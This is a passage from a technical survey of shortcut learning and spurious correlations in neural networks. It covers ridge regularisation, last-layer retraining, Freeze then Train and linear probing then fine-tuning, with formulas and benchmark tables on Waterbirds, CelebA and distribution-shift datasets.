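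The results for final predictions on real images are weaker evidence because, for Waterbirds and CelebA, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut label from trained networks' predictions on the test set. They divided the images into four groups by class and spurious feature, and gave each group the label that the network predicted for most of its images. On Waterbirds, the network predicted "waterbird" for 93% of waterbirds on water, but for only 47% of waterbirds on land and 24% of landbirds on water. The shortcut label was therefore "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water.

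This label was chosen to match the majority of predictions in each group, so it must match the networks' test predictions at least as often as the true label does. It matched about 83% of them, compared with 82% for the true label. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. The results for the separate groups are more informative, because they show that the networks use both the bird and the background, as the training optimum does in the clean-core case.

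Availability can also fail to identify the shortcut a network ends up using. When Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, the network first learned to classify every image as a landbird, since most were. Labels based on the background alone had lower availability than the true labels, yet the final predictions were closer to the background labels. They suggest that the more frequent class had become another shortcut, which the network learned before the background.

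### Ridge regularisation

The optimum for the running example uses the spurious feature because x₂ contains information about the label that x₁ lacks, namely the core noise. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, consider data in which the spurious feature adds no such information. The label is a linear function of the core feature plus noise independent of both features, so the spurious feature is correlated with the label only through the core feature. With unlimited data and no penalty, the best fit gives the spurious feature zero weight.

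Practitioners often add a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as ridge regularisation, to reduce overfitting. The predictor then minimises

average squared error + λ‖v‖²

where v holds the coefficients on all the inputs. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core part of each input with that of an unrelated example and compute the covariance between the resulting output and the original label. A predictor that ignores the spurious feature scores zero.

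When the numbers of examples and inputs are both large, this reliance is close to

θᵀΣP(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ

Here θ holds the true coefficients, which are zero for the spurious inputs, and Σ is the covariance of all the inputs. The matrix P keeps the spurious coordinates and sets the core ones to zero. The number τ is an effective ridge strength that accounts for the limited data. For m training examples, it solves

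τ(1 − trace(Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹)/m) = λ

In this formula, (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ is the average predictor that ridge regression finds, P selects its spurious part, and θᵀΣ measures how strongly that part varies with the label. τ equals λ with unlimited data and is larger with less data. For instance, λ = 0.1 gives τ ≈ 0.17 for 1,000 examples of 500 uncorrelated inputs with variance 1.

If λ is zero and there are more examples than inputs, ordinary least squares gives the true coefficients on average, so the expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero. A positive λ shifts some weight to the spurious feature, because two correlated inputs can carry the same signal with a smaller penalty than one. For example, splitting a weight of 1 into two halves lowers the sum of squares from 1 to ½.

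With unlimited data, the effect is easy to calculate for one spurious input and one core input that has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1.

| Ridge strength | Correlation of the inputs | Variance of spurious input | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.27 |

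Reliance on the spurious feature first rises with the penalty and then falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks all the weights towards zero. Reliance also rises with the correlation between the features. Bombari and Mondelli express this correlation through the Schur complement, the part of the spurious feature's covariance that the core feature cannot explain. The smaller this part is, the more easily the spurious feature can replace the core one.

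The last two rows of the table show the effect of simplicity. An input with a large variance needs only a small weight to contribute to the output, so it adds little to the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli describe a feature's simplicity by the eigenvalues of its covariance. A simple feature, such as colour in an image, has its variance concentrated in a few directions, whereas the shape of a digit varies by smaller amounts in many directions. In the first explanation, a large variance makes a linear network learn a feature sooner. Here it affects the final predictor, even if that predictor comes from solving a matrix equation without training.

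They also prove that the penalty λ that minimises test error on the training distribution lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature still rises with λ. An engineer who tunes λ on validation data from that distribution and then lowers it slightly would therefore reduce the reliance but slightly worsen the validation error.

### Over-parameterisation and noisy inputs

A model can behave as if it had a ridge penalty even when nobody has added one. Bombari and Mondelli showed that random-feature regression with many more hidden units than training examples is equivalent to linear regression with a ridge penalty. The linear part of the activation function passes on the inputs, while the nonlinear part acts approximately like independent noise added for each example, which has the same effect as a penalty. The model therefore relies on the spurious feature even if its last layer has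 no penalty, although the unpenalised best fit would not. Their experiments on Gaussian data, CIFAR-10 and a coloured version of MNIST supported the theory.

In the error for Lim and colleagues' four clusters, the term σ²(w₁² + w₂²) is exactly a ridge penalty of strength σ². Spread within the clusters therefore shifts weight from the rare direction to the common one, as a ridge penalty would.

This suggests that adding noise to the inputs should increase reliance on a shortcut, even if the noise contains no information about the label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports this effect in a neural network trained on Colored-MNIST. Without added noise, the network learned the colour first, but the digit later became dominant. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the images strengthened the bias towards colour. Noise may also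 obscure the digit more than the colour, because the digit's shape depends on fine detail spread over the image, and this too would make the best fit rely more on colour.

### When the core feature determines the label

The main objection is that the best fit often doesn't need the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues point out that the bird determines the label in Waterbirds and the hair determines it in CelebA. The ideal predictor for the training data would therefore ignore the background and the gender. In the running example, the spurious weight c/(c + s) is likewise 0 when there is no core noise. Yet networks trained on Waterbirds and CelebA do use the spurious feature.

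Part of the answer is that a network receives pixels rather than the bird's species. If a bird is small or partly hidden, any estimate of its species from the pixels contains some error, which acts as core noise. Using the background then improves the best available prediction. The size of this effect depends on how well that kind of network could recognise the birds. Ye and colleagues leave this error out when they assign Waterbirds 0% core noise.

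The two theoretical papers answer the objection differently. In Bombari and Mondelli's model, the spurious feature adds no information, but a penalty or a very wide random hidden layer still makes the predictor use it. In Lim and colleagues' model, each cluster has a single label, but a linear predictor has to compromise between clusters of different sizes. Reliance caused by a ridge penalty disappears as the penalty shrinks and the data grow, but reliance caused by core noise or unequal clusters remains even with unlimited data unless the mixture of examples changes.

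Both papers mainly analyse squared loss. Lim and colleagues also assume unlimited data, and their result for cross-entropy holds only in the limit of a strong penalty on the output. Bombari and Mondelli treat limited data, but only for linear regression and random features. Neither theory covers a network that learns its own features under ordinary cross-entropy and fits every training example. In that setting, many predictors fit the training data perfectly, so the best fit alone does not determine which one the network reaches.

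Experiments on nonlinear networks found that reliance on a spurious feature also depends on batch size and initial weights, neither of which should change the best fit to the training data. That fit depends only on the data, the loss and the set of functions that the model can compute. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* found that smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats in data where 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. When trained from scratch, the network relied more on the animals' colour. When it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, it relied more on the animals themselves.

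## Third explanation: the core feature is learned but the last layer misuses it

According to the third explanation, a network that relies on a spurious feature has usually learned the core feature too, but its last layer gives the spurious one too much weight. The main evidence comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). They refitted only the last layer of a network trained on Waterbirds, using a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird type and background were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. In linear networks, refitting the last layer works this well only if the core feature has little noise or the hidden layer represents the two features separately.

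### Evidence that networks learn the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues first checked whether ordinary training had taught the network to recognise birds. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how strongly bird type correlated with background, then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey backgrounds.

| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
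|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. It misclassified most such images in its worst group, but it recognised the birds well when the background was removed. The networks' output for a whole image was also close to the sum of their outputs for the bird and for the background.

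These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may already have contained good bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks without pretraining on Dominoes, a set of images with two halves. One half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The other half shows the core feature, which is a digit from a harder pair, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

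When the spurious digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear classifier fitted on balanced data to the network's features recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the core half alone. When the digit always matched, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. The linear classifier still recovered the core feature accurately for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks.

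The retraining method, Deep Feature Reweighting, fits a logistic regression to the trained network's features on each of ten balanced subsets of the validation data, then averages the weights. The table includes two text benchmarks. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of demographic groups.

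| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In 2022 these results were competitive with the best methods, including Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy fell because the average weights each group by its frequency in the training set, where the spurious feature helps.

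Retraining the last layer helped less with texture bias, the tendency of ImageNet classifiers to classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so the last layer was only part of the problem.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

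Later work has confirmed that last-layer retraining is effective but has changed the explanation. Some studies had found that it helped even without group-balanced data, and Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point, but they found no such collapse during training of the usual length.

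They then varied the group balance of both the training data and the retraining data. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. Retraining on data with a given balance gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on data with that balance.

This result fits both the second and third explanations. Features learned from unbalanced data were nearly as useful as features learned from balanced data, so the features were not the main problem. But a new last layer fitted to unbalanced data was about as biased as the old one. The last layer's weights suit the data used to fit it, so it "misuses" the features only when judged on the test data.

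Some of the misuse comes from the fitting method. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples, logistic regression with a very weak penalty approaches the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Like a ridge penalty, this solution favours features with large variance. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) removed this preference by whitening the network's learned features before fitting the last layer. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points, even though they fitted the last layer to the ordinary training data. On MultiNLI the change was not statistically significant, perhaps because negation words are not a high-variance feature.

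Holstege and colleagues also analysed a synthetic model with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise inputs than examples. After whitening, the classifier's coefficients on the core and spurious features approach the same limits as those of the least-squares training optimum. Whitening therefore removes the extra reliance caused by differences in variance, but not the reliance present in the least-squares fit.

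Retraining also needs suitable data. The Waterbirds validation set that Ye and colleagues used for retraining has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested harder conditions, with little data and a very strong correlation in both the training and validation sets. Methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO. With so few minority examples for validation, choosing models and settings became unreliable.

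### A linear model of retraining

According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the original argument is that ordinary training learns features "well and independently". Ye and colleagues studied a linear network in which the same hidden units receive both core and spurious inputs, so the features may not be independent.

Their model is the running example with many core inputs x₁ and many spurious inputs x₂. Let β and γ be lists of coefficients, each of length 1. Then

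- y = β·x₁ + core noise.
- x₂ = yγ + spurious noise in training, and x₂ = spurious noise alone at test.

As before, c is the variance of the core noise and s is the variance of the spurious noise, now in each coordinate. The network has fewer hidden units than inputs. It computes

h = Gx₁ + Hx₂

output = b·h

where G and H hold the hidden layer's weights on the two kinds of input, and b is the last layer. Gradient flow trains all the weights on unlimited training data. Retraining then keeps G and H and chooses the b with the lowest error on unlimited test data.

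If c is smaller than s, Ye and colleagues prove that the test error after retraining is at most

c(1 + c/s)

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. The proof assumes that the network's overall coefficients never come close to zero during training. Since c is the lowest possible test error, retraining is nearly optimal when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise.

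One particular choice of last layer explains the bound. At the training optimum the network computes

αβ·x₁ + (1 − α)γ·x₂, with α = s/(c + s)

At test only the first term contains any signal, and it is α times the size it should be. Dividing b by α corrects this, but because the last layer acts on the mixture in h, the division also increases the spurious coefficients from (1 − α)γ to (c/s)γ. Since x₂ is pure noise at test, these coefficients add s(c/s)² = c²/s to the error. The total is c + c²/s, which bounds the error of the best b from above.

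### Retraining one hidden unit

With one hidden unit, retraining can only multiply the whole output by some number r. For the running example, the test error is then

(1 − rα)² + c + r²(1 − α)²s

The first term is the missing signal, which a larger r reduces as long as rα is below 1. The last term is the noise from the spurious input, which a larger r always increases. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

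r = α / (α² + (1 − α)²s)

and substituting this back gives

test error after retraining = c + c²/(s + c²)

| | Noisy-core case | Clean-core case |
|---|---|---|
| Core and spurious coefficients before retraining | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Test error before retraining | 1.104 | 0.156 |
| Test error if the core coefficient is restored to 1 | 2.0 | 0.125 |
| Best r | 1.92 | 1.22 |
| Core and spurious coefficients after retraining | 0.38 and 1.54 | 0.98 and 0.24 |
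| Test error after retraining | 1.015 | 0.124 |
| Lowest possible test error | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the clean-core case, retraining removes more than half of the avoidable error, and the result is just below the bound of 0.125. In the noisy-core case, it removes only about an eighth. Restoring the core coefficient to 1 would require multiplying both coefficients by 5, which would raise the spurious coefficient to 4. The best compromise nearly doubles both, so the retrained network puts more weight on the spurious input than before.

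If the spurious noise shrinks to zero while the core noise stays the same, the error after retraining approaches 1 + c, the error from always predicting zero. The failure on Dominoes may be similar. There the spurious digit always matched the label, and cars and trucks were the hardest core feature to recognise, so errors in recognising them may have acted as core noise.

### The lower bound

For the full model, Ye and colleagues derive an exact formula for the ratio of the error after retraining to the lowest possible error. It holds at the end of training if the rows of G are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of hidden units cancels all the core inputs:

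ratio = 1 + (c/s) γᵀ(I + sHᵀ(GΣ₁Gᵀ)⁻¹H)⁻¹γ

Here Σ₁ is the covariance of the core inputs. The factor multiplying c/s is between 0 and 1. In the running example with one hidden unit, this factor is 1/(1 + c²/s), or about 0.98 in the clean-core case and 0.38 in the noisy-core case.

When c is larger than s, they use this formula to prove that the ratio is at least

1 + (c/2s) × min(1, 1/(2s‖Σ₁⁻¹‖‖G⁺‖²))

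where ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest singular value and G⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of G. The norm of G⁺ is large if the hidden layer responds only weakly to some combination of core inputs. For the noisy-core case with one hidden unit and very small starting weights, the bound gives a test error of at least 0.59, well below the actual 1.015.

Ye and colleagues conclude that retraining can leave an error c/s times larger than the best possible. This conclusion holds only while the minimum in the formula stays well above zero. Retraining can always set the last layer to zero, so it never leaves an error larger than the variance of the label, which is 1.4 in the noisy-core case.

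### Why the hidden layer must keep the features apart

Retraining is limited because the hidden layer is too narrow, or too low in rank, to separate the core and spurious features. If the rows of G are linearly independent, only one last layer produces the core coefficients β. That last layer also produces the spurious coefficients (c/s)γ, so no choice of b keeps all of the core signal and none of the spurious input. The rows can be independent only if there are no more hidden units than core inputs. Ye and colleagues mention a weaker condition, that there are fewer hidden units than core and spurious inputs combined.

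A second hidden unit can remove the limit in the running example. Suppose one unit computes 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and the other computes x₁ + x₂. Then −5/3 times the first plus 4/3 times the second is exactly x₁. Retraining then reaches the lowest possible test error (0.4 in the noisy-core case), however strongly the original last layer relied on x₂.

Gradient flow keeps the difference between GGᵀ + HHᵀ and bbᵀ constant. If the starting weights are very small, this difference is almost zero, so GGᵀ + HHᵀ stays close to bbᵀ, which has rank one. All the hidden units then compute nearly the same mixture of inputs, so a wide network gains little over a single unit.

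In principle, the last layer can separate the features even if the units differ only slightly, but it needs large weights to do so. If the second unit computes 0.21x₁ + 0.79x₂ instead, the last layer needs weights of −79 and 80 to isolate x₁. Weights this large are difficult to estimate from a small retraining set, and a penalty on large weights would discourage them. Larger starting weights make the features easier to separate because they leave the units more varied. Nonlinear networks may also keep the features apart. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* reports preliminary evidence of separate core and spurious subnetworks in ReLU networks.

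### Varying the noise in image data

To test the role of noise, Ye and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on a version of Dominoes with cars and trucks as the core feature and digits as the spurious one. They set the core noise and the spurious noise separately to 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% by flipping labels before joining the two halves of each image, which gave 25 combinations. For each combination, they retrained the last layer twice, once on the features of the trained network and once on the ImageNet features it had started from.

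Training improved accuracy after retraining by 6.7 percentage points when the core noise was lower than the spurious noise. As the core noise rose or the spurious noise fell, this benefit shrank and then became a loss of up to 12 points. Flipped labels could damage features even without a spurious correlation, so the effect of core noise alone would be weak evidence for the theory. The effect of spurious noise is more informative because, at a fixed level of core noise, making the digits more reliable made the learned features less useful.

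On Waterbirds and CelebA, they varied only the core noise, from 0% to 10%. The spurious noise was 5% on Waterbirds and 6% on CelebA, where they had removed most of the dark-haired women to make gender a better predictor. The worst group here is the one with lower accuracy out of two groups defined by the spurious feature alone, so the worst-group accuracies are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues.

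On Waterbirds, training raised worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.8 points without core noise but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise. Training already lowered accuracy at 6% core noise, just above the level of the spurious noise, as the theory suggests. On CelebA, the benefit fell from 2.5 points to 0.5 as core noise increased, but training never lowered accuracy, even when the core noise was well above the spurious noise. The direction of the effect matches the theory on all three datasets, but the noise level at which training becomes harmful does not always match.

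### Freeze then Train

Because training on labels favours the less noisy feature, Ye and colleagues proposed an algorithm that learns some of the features without labels. Freeze then Train has three steps:

1. Take a pretrained network and apply principal component analysis to its features on the training data. This finds the directions in which the features vary most, without using the labels. Keep these directions as a fraction p of the final features and freeze them.
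2. Train a second copy of the network on the labels to produce the remaining features, together with a last layer that uses both sets.
3. Retrain the last layer on data from the test distribution.

In the linear model, the error after retraining provably approaches the lowest possible value, c, for almost all noise levels. The proof requires that β lie within a small number of high-variance directions of the core inputs, and that the algorithm freeze more features than there are such directions.

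The running example shows why two sets of features help. In the noisy-core case, the main principal direction gives the feature x₁ + 1.28x₂, while training on the labels gives the output 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. Because these mix x₁ and x₂ in different proportions, subtracting 2.35 times the second from 1.47 times the first leaves x₁, so retraining can reach a test error of 0.4 instead of 1.015. The method fails only if both mixtures have the same proportions.

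The table shows worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining for ordinary training, for Freeze then Train with p = 0.25, and for principal components alone.

| Dataset and core noise | Ordinary training | Freeze then Train | Principal components alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| Waterbirds, 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds, 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
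| CelebA, 0% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| CelebA, 6% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 92.2% |
| CelebA, 10% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

On Waterbirds, Freeze then Train does slightly worse than ordinary training when there is no core noise and almost five points better when core noise is 10%. Most of that gain comes from keeping pretrained features that ordinary training would have changed, since the principal components alone do even better at that noise level. On CelebA, the principal components alone do worse than ordinary training at every noise level shown, so the features learned from labels matter more. Across the 25 combinations on Dominoes, Freeze then Train improved average worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 78.1%.

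Just Train Twice did poorly on noisy data. With 10% core noise on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy after retraining was 78.6%, nine points lower than with ordinary training. When labels are noisy, many of the examples it gives extra weight to are mislabelled.

Freeze then Train also did better than ordinary training on three benchmarks whose test images came from a different source or had a different style, with no spurious feature or label noise deliberately added. The average gains were 2.4 points on PACS, 2.8 on Office-Home and 2.3 on VLCS. All of these experiments began with a pretrained network. Principal component analysis would not work on the features of a randomly initialised network, so Ye and colleagues suggest learning the first set of features with another label-free method, such as contrastive learning. If that method also misses the core feature, Freeze then Train may do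 no better than ordinary training.

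## What fine-tuning does to good pretrained features

Most networks start from pretrained features, and further training can damage those features even when the new data contain no spurious feature. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Linear probing freezes the features and trains only a new last layer, called the head. It resembles last-layer retraining but uses the ordinary training data. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the training distribution but about 7 percentage points less accurate after a distribution shift. They explained this result with a theorem about two-layer linear networks.

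### The linear model

The network computes b·Wx, where W turns d inputs into k features and b is the head. The true rule has the same form, y = b\*·W\*x, and the label contains no noise. The model makes four further assumptions:

- The pretrained feature layer W₀ is within a small distance ε of W\*, apart from a rotation that the head could undo. The rows of both matrices are perpendicular and have length 1.
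- The head starts at b₀, which is random or zero.
- The training inputs span only part of the input space. For example, there might be 10,000 inputs, 100 features and training data that vary in 5,000 directions.
- After the shift, the inputs vary in every direction, but the rule for the label stays the same.

This is a covariate shift. Many linear predictors fit the training data perfectly and differ only in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. In the running example, a single predictor fits best because the training inputs vary in both directions. Dominé and colleagues' exact solutions for training from pretrained weights don't apply here because they require whitened inputs.

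### Features change only along training directions

Let eᵢ be the current error y − b·Wx on training example i. Up to the choice of time unit, gradient flow gives

dW/dt = the sum over i of eᵢ b xᵢᵀ

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then xᵢᵀu is zero for all i, so fine-tuning never changes its features Wu. Fine-tuning does change the features of inputs similar to the training examples. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

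Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one pretrained feature, 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. The true label is 0.75 times this feature, or 0.6x₁ + 0.45x₂. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero, so the feature is 0.8x₁ and the label is 0.6x₁. Linear probing therefore sets the head to 0.75, which is correct for every input.

Full fine-tuning also changes the feature's coefficient on x₁. If a is this coefficient and b is the head, training stops when ab = 0.6, and a² − b² stays constant along the way. These two conditions determine the end point for any starting head:

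| Starting head | Final head | Final feature | Final predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.6x₁ + 0.36x₂ |
| 2 | 1.86 | 0.32x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.6x₁ + 1.12x₂ |
| −1 | −0.90 | −0.67x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.6x₁ − 0.54x₂ |
| 0.75, from linear probing | 0.75 | 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.6x₁ + 0.45x₂ |

All four predictors fit the training data perfectly. In the first three rows, fine-tuning has adjusted the head and the feature's coefficient on x₁ to match each other, but the same head also multiplies the coefficient on x₂, which has not changed. With a starting head of −1, the effect of x₂ even has the wrong sign.

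Early stopping doesn't help. A head that starts at 0 rises only to 0.6, short of 0.75, so the coefficient on x₂ is too small throughout training. A head that starts at 2 falls only to 1.86, so the coefficient is always too large.

### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in larger networks at every time during training. They had no closed-form solution for the weights, so they used two quantities that gradient flow conserves. The first is Wu for every direction u outside the training data, and the second is the matrix bbᵀ − WWᵀ, which generalizes the constant a² − b².

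The argument is simplest when the pretrained features are perfect. Suppose that at some time the network is correct on all inputs. On inputs perpendicular to the training data, the features are still W₀x. If these inputs together activate all k features, the network can be correct on them only if b = b\*, so the head must have moved from b₀ to b\*. Multiplying the conserved matrix by b\* on both sides gives

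(b·b\*)² − ‖Wᵀb\*‖² = (b₀·b\*)² − ‖W₀ᵀb\*‖²

Since b = b\* and the network is correct everywhere, Wᵀb\* and W₀ᵀb\* both equal the true coefficients on the inputs. Their squared lengths cancel, which leaves (b\*·b\*)² = (b₀·b\*)². A random initial head b₀ almost never satisfies this equation, and a zero head never does. So at every time during fine-tuning, the network is wrong on some inputs.

The full theorem allows imperfect features and puts a number on the error:

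√(error after the shift) ≥ √σ × [(cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε]

The vector w\* holds the true coefficients on the inputs, and σ is the smallest average squared size of the shifted inputs in any direction. θ is the largest angle between the pretrained feature directions and the directions missing from training. φ is the head's initial misalignment, where φ² = |(b₀·b\*)² − (b\*·b\*)²|. In the two-input example with a starting head of zero and uncorrelated test inputs of variance 1, the bound is 0.083 and the actual value at the end of training is 0.09.

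The bound becomes uninformative when ε is large, because errors from pretraining and fine-tuning could cancel. When the features are good, linear probing does better than full fine-tuning after the shift, and its error becomes negligible by comparison as ε approaches zero. On the training distribution, full fine-tuning does better if the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the data exactly.

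### Training the head first

A possible remedy for the misalignment φ is to train the head alone and then fine-tune the whole network. Kumar and colleagues call this linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT). Practitioners had already used it, but not for robustness to distribution shift.

The proof that linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) works covers only perfect features. With perfect features, linear probing already brings the training error to zero, so the gradient vanishes and fine-tuning changes nothing. For imperfect features, Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on the error of LP-FT, so the evidence that it works for them comes from experiments.

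### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues used image networks pretrained in several ways, including CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. The table shows the average accuracies and the results for four of the shifts.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution, average of six | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
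| Shifted data, average of ten | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, a different photograph collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, collected in nearly the same way | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The average gap depends heavily on DomainNet and two ImageNet variants, where linear probing led by 18 to 24 points. On the other five shifts where it won, it led by 3 to 6 points.

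Kumar and colleagues also tested the proposed cause by choosing the stopping time and learning rate using the shifted test data, which would be impossible in practice. Full fine-tuning still did worse than linear probing, as the theorem predicts, averaging 61.3% accuracy compared with 67.1%.

They then measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on Living-17, a set of animal photographs whose test images show different subtypes of the same animals. The average distance was 0.0188 for images from the training distribution and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The smaller change for shifted images agrees with the theory, but the linear model predicts no change outside the training directions, and the features of shifted images moved almost as much as the others. LP-FT moved both by about a twentieth as much.

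The advantage of linear probing disappeared when either of its main conditions failed:

- **Weak features.** With an older pretrained network that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning reached 71% on the shifted Living-17 images and linear probing 66%.
- **A small shift.** Full fine-tuning won by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by about 2 on ImageNetV2, another test set built to resemble the original.

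### Later work on head-first training

LP-FT has since become a common baseline, used for example in *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. Later studies confirm that LP-FT changes features less at first, but their results differ on whether this protection lasts.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) gives a second reason why linear probing before fine-tuning works. Under lazy training, the change in the features is proportional to the size of the head, while the part of the output change that comes from the features is proportional to the square of that size. With a larger head, the features therefore need to change less to fit the labels. Linear probing with cross-entropy makes the head much larger. In one task with RoBERTa, a language model, it raised the head's norm from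 0.8 to 31, whereas full fine-tuning barely changed the norm. Features also moved less when Tomihari and Sato enlarged the head by hand.

The large head makes the model overconfident. In the same task, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a suitable constant reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively.

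Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, argue that linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) only delays distortion when a task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. In that case, linear probing gives the existing features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. As the network learns the new feature, these weights must change, and the old features change with them. In a simulation with 20 pretrained features and one new one, LP-FT did well at first but ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning.

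Their alternative trains the head much faster than the hidden layer. In their model, a hidden unit's weight vector changes direction at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its length, so small unused units can learn the new feature while the pretrained units hardly change. The number of examples needed grows with the number of input dimensions but not with the number of pretrained features. The proof covers an idealised limit with perpendicular features and test data from the training distribution. Which method works better in practice remains unsettled, since Kumar and colleagues had earlier found that LP-FT outperformed training with a faster-learning head on Living-17.

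A different architecture can also avoid the problem. In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own pathway to the output. Small initial weights then favour solutions that use few inputs, and this preference can make up for information missing from the training data. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of such networks after pretraining and fine-tuning, using a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. The error is the distance between the true and learned coefficients, so it counts every input direction. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the first layer than in the second let the network reuse and refine its features. This helped most when the new task needed only some of the pretrained features. The same starting scales also affected the accuracy of ResNets on images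 and of transformers on modular arithmetic.

*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves and Boursier, 2026) likewise shows that pretrained weights can reduce the number of examples needed to recover the true coefficients. These results show that fine-tuning does not always ruin predictions in directions missing from the data. They don't contradict the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, which concerns fully connected layers.

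### Large pretrained models

Kumar and colleagues expected the disadvantage of full fine-tuning to grow as pretrained features improved. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) fits this expectation. It reports that models pretrained on the largest datasets, including one with about two billion captioned images, were less robust after ordinary fine-tuning than models pretrained on smaller ones. The models pretrained on the largest datasets had better features to lose, but this did not fully explain the drop.

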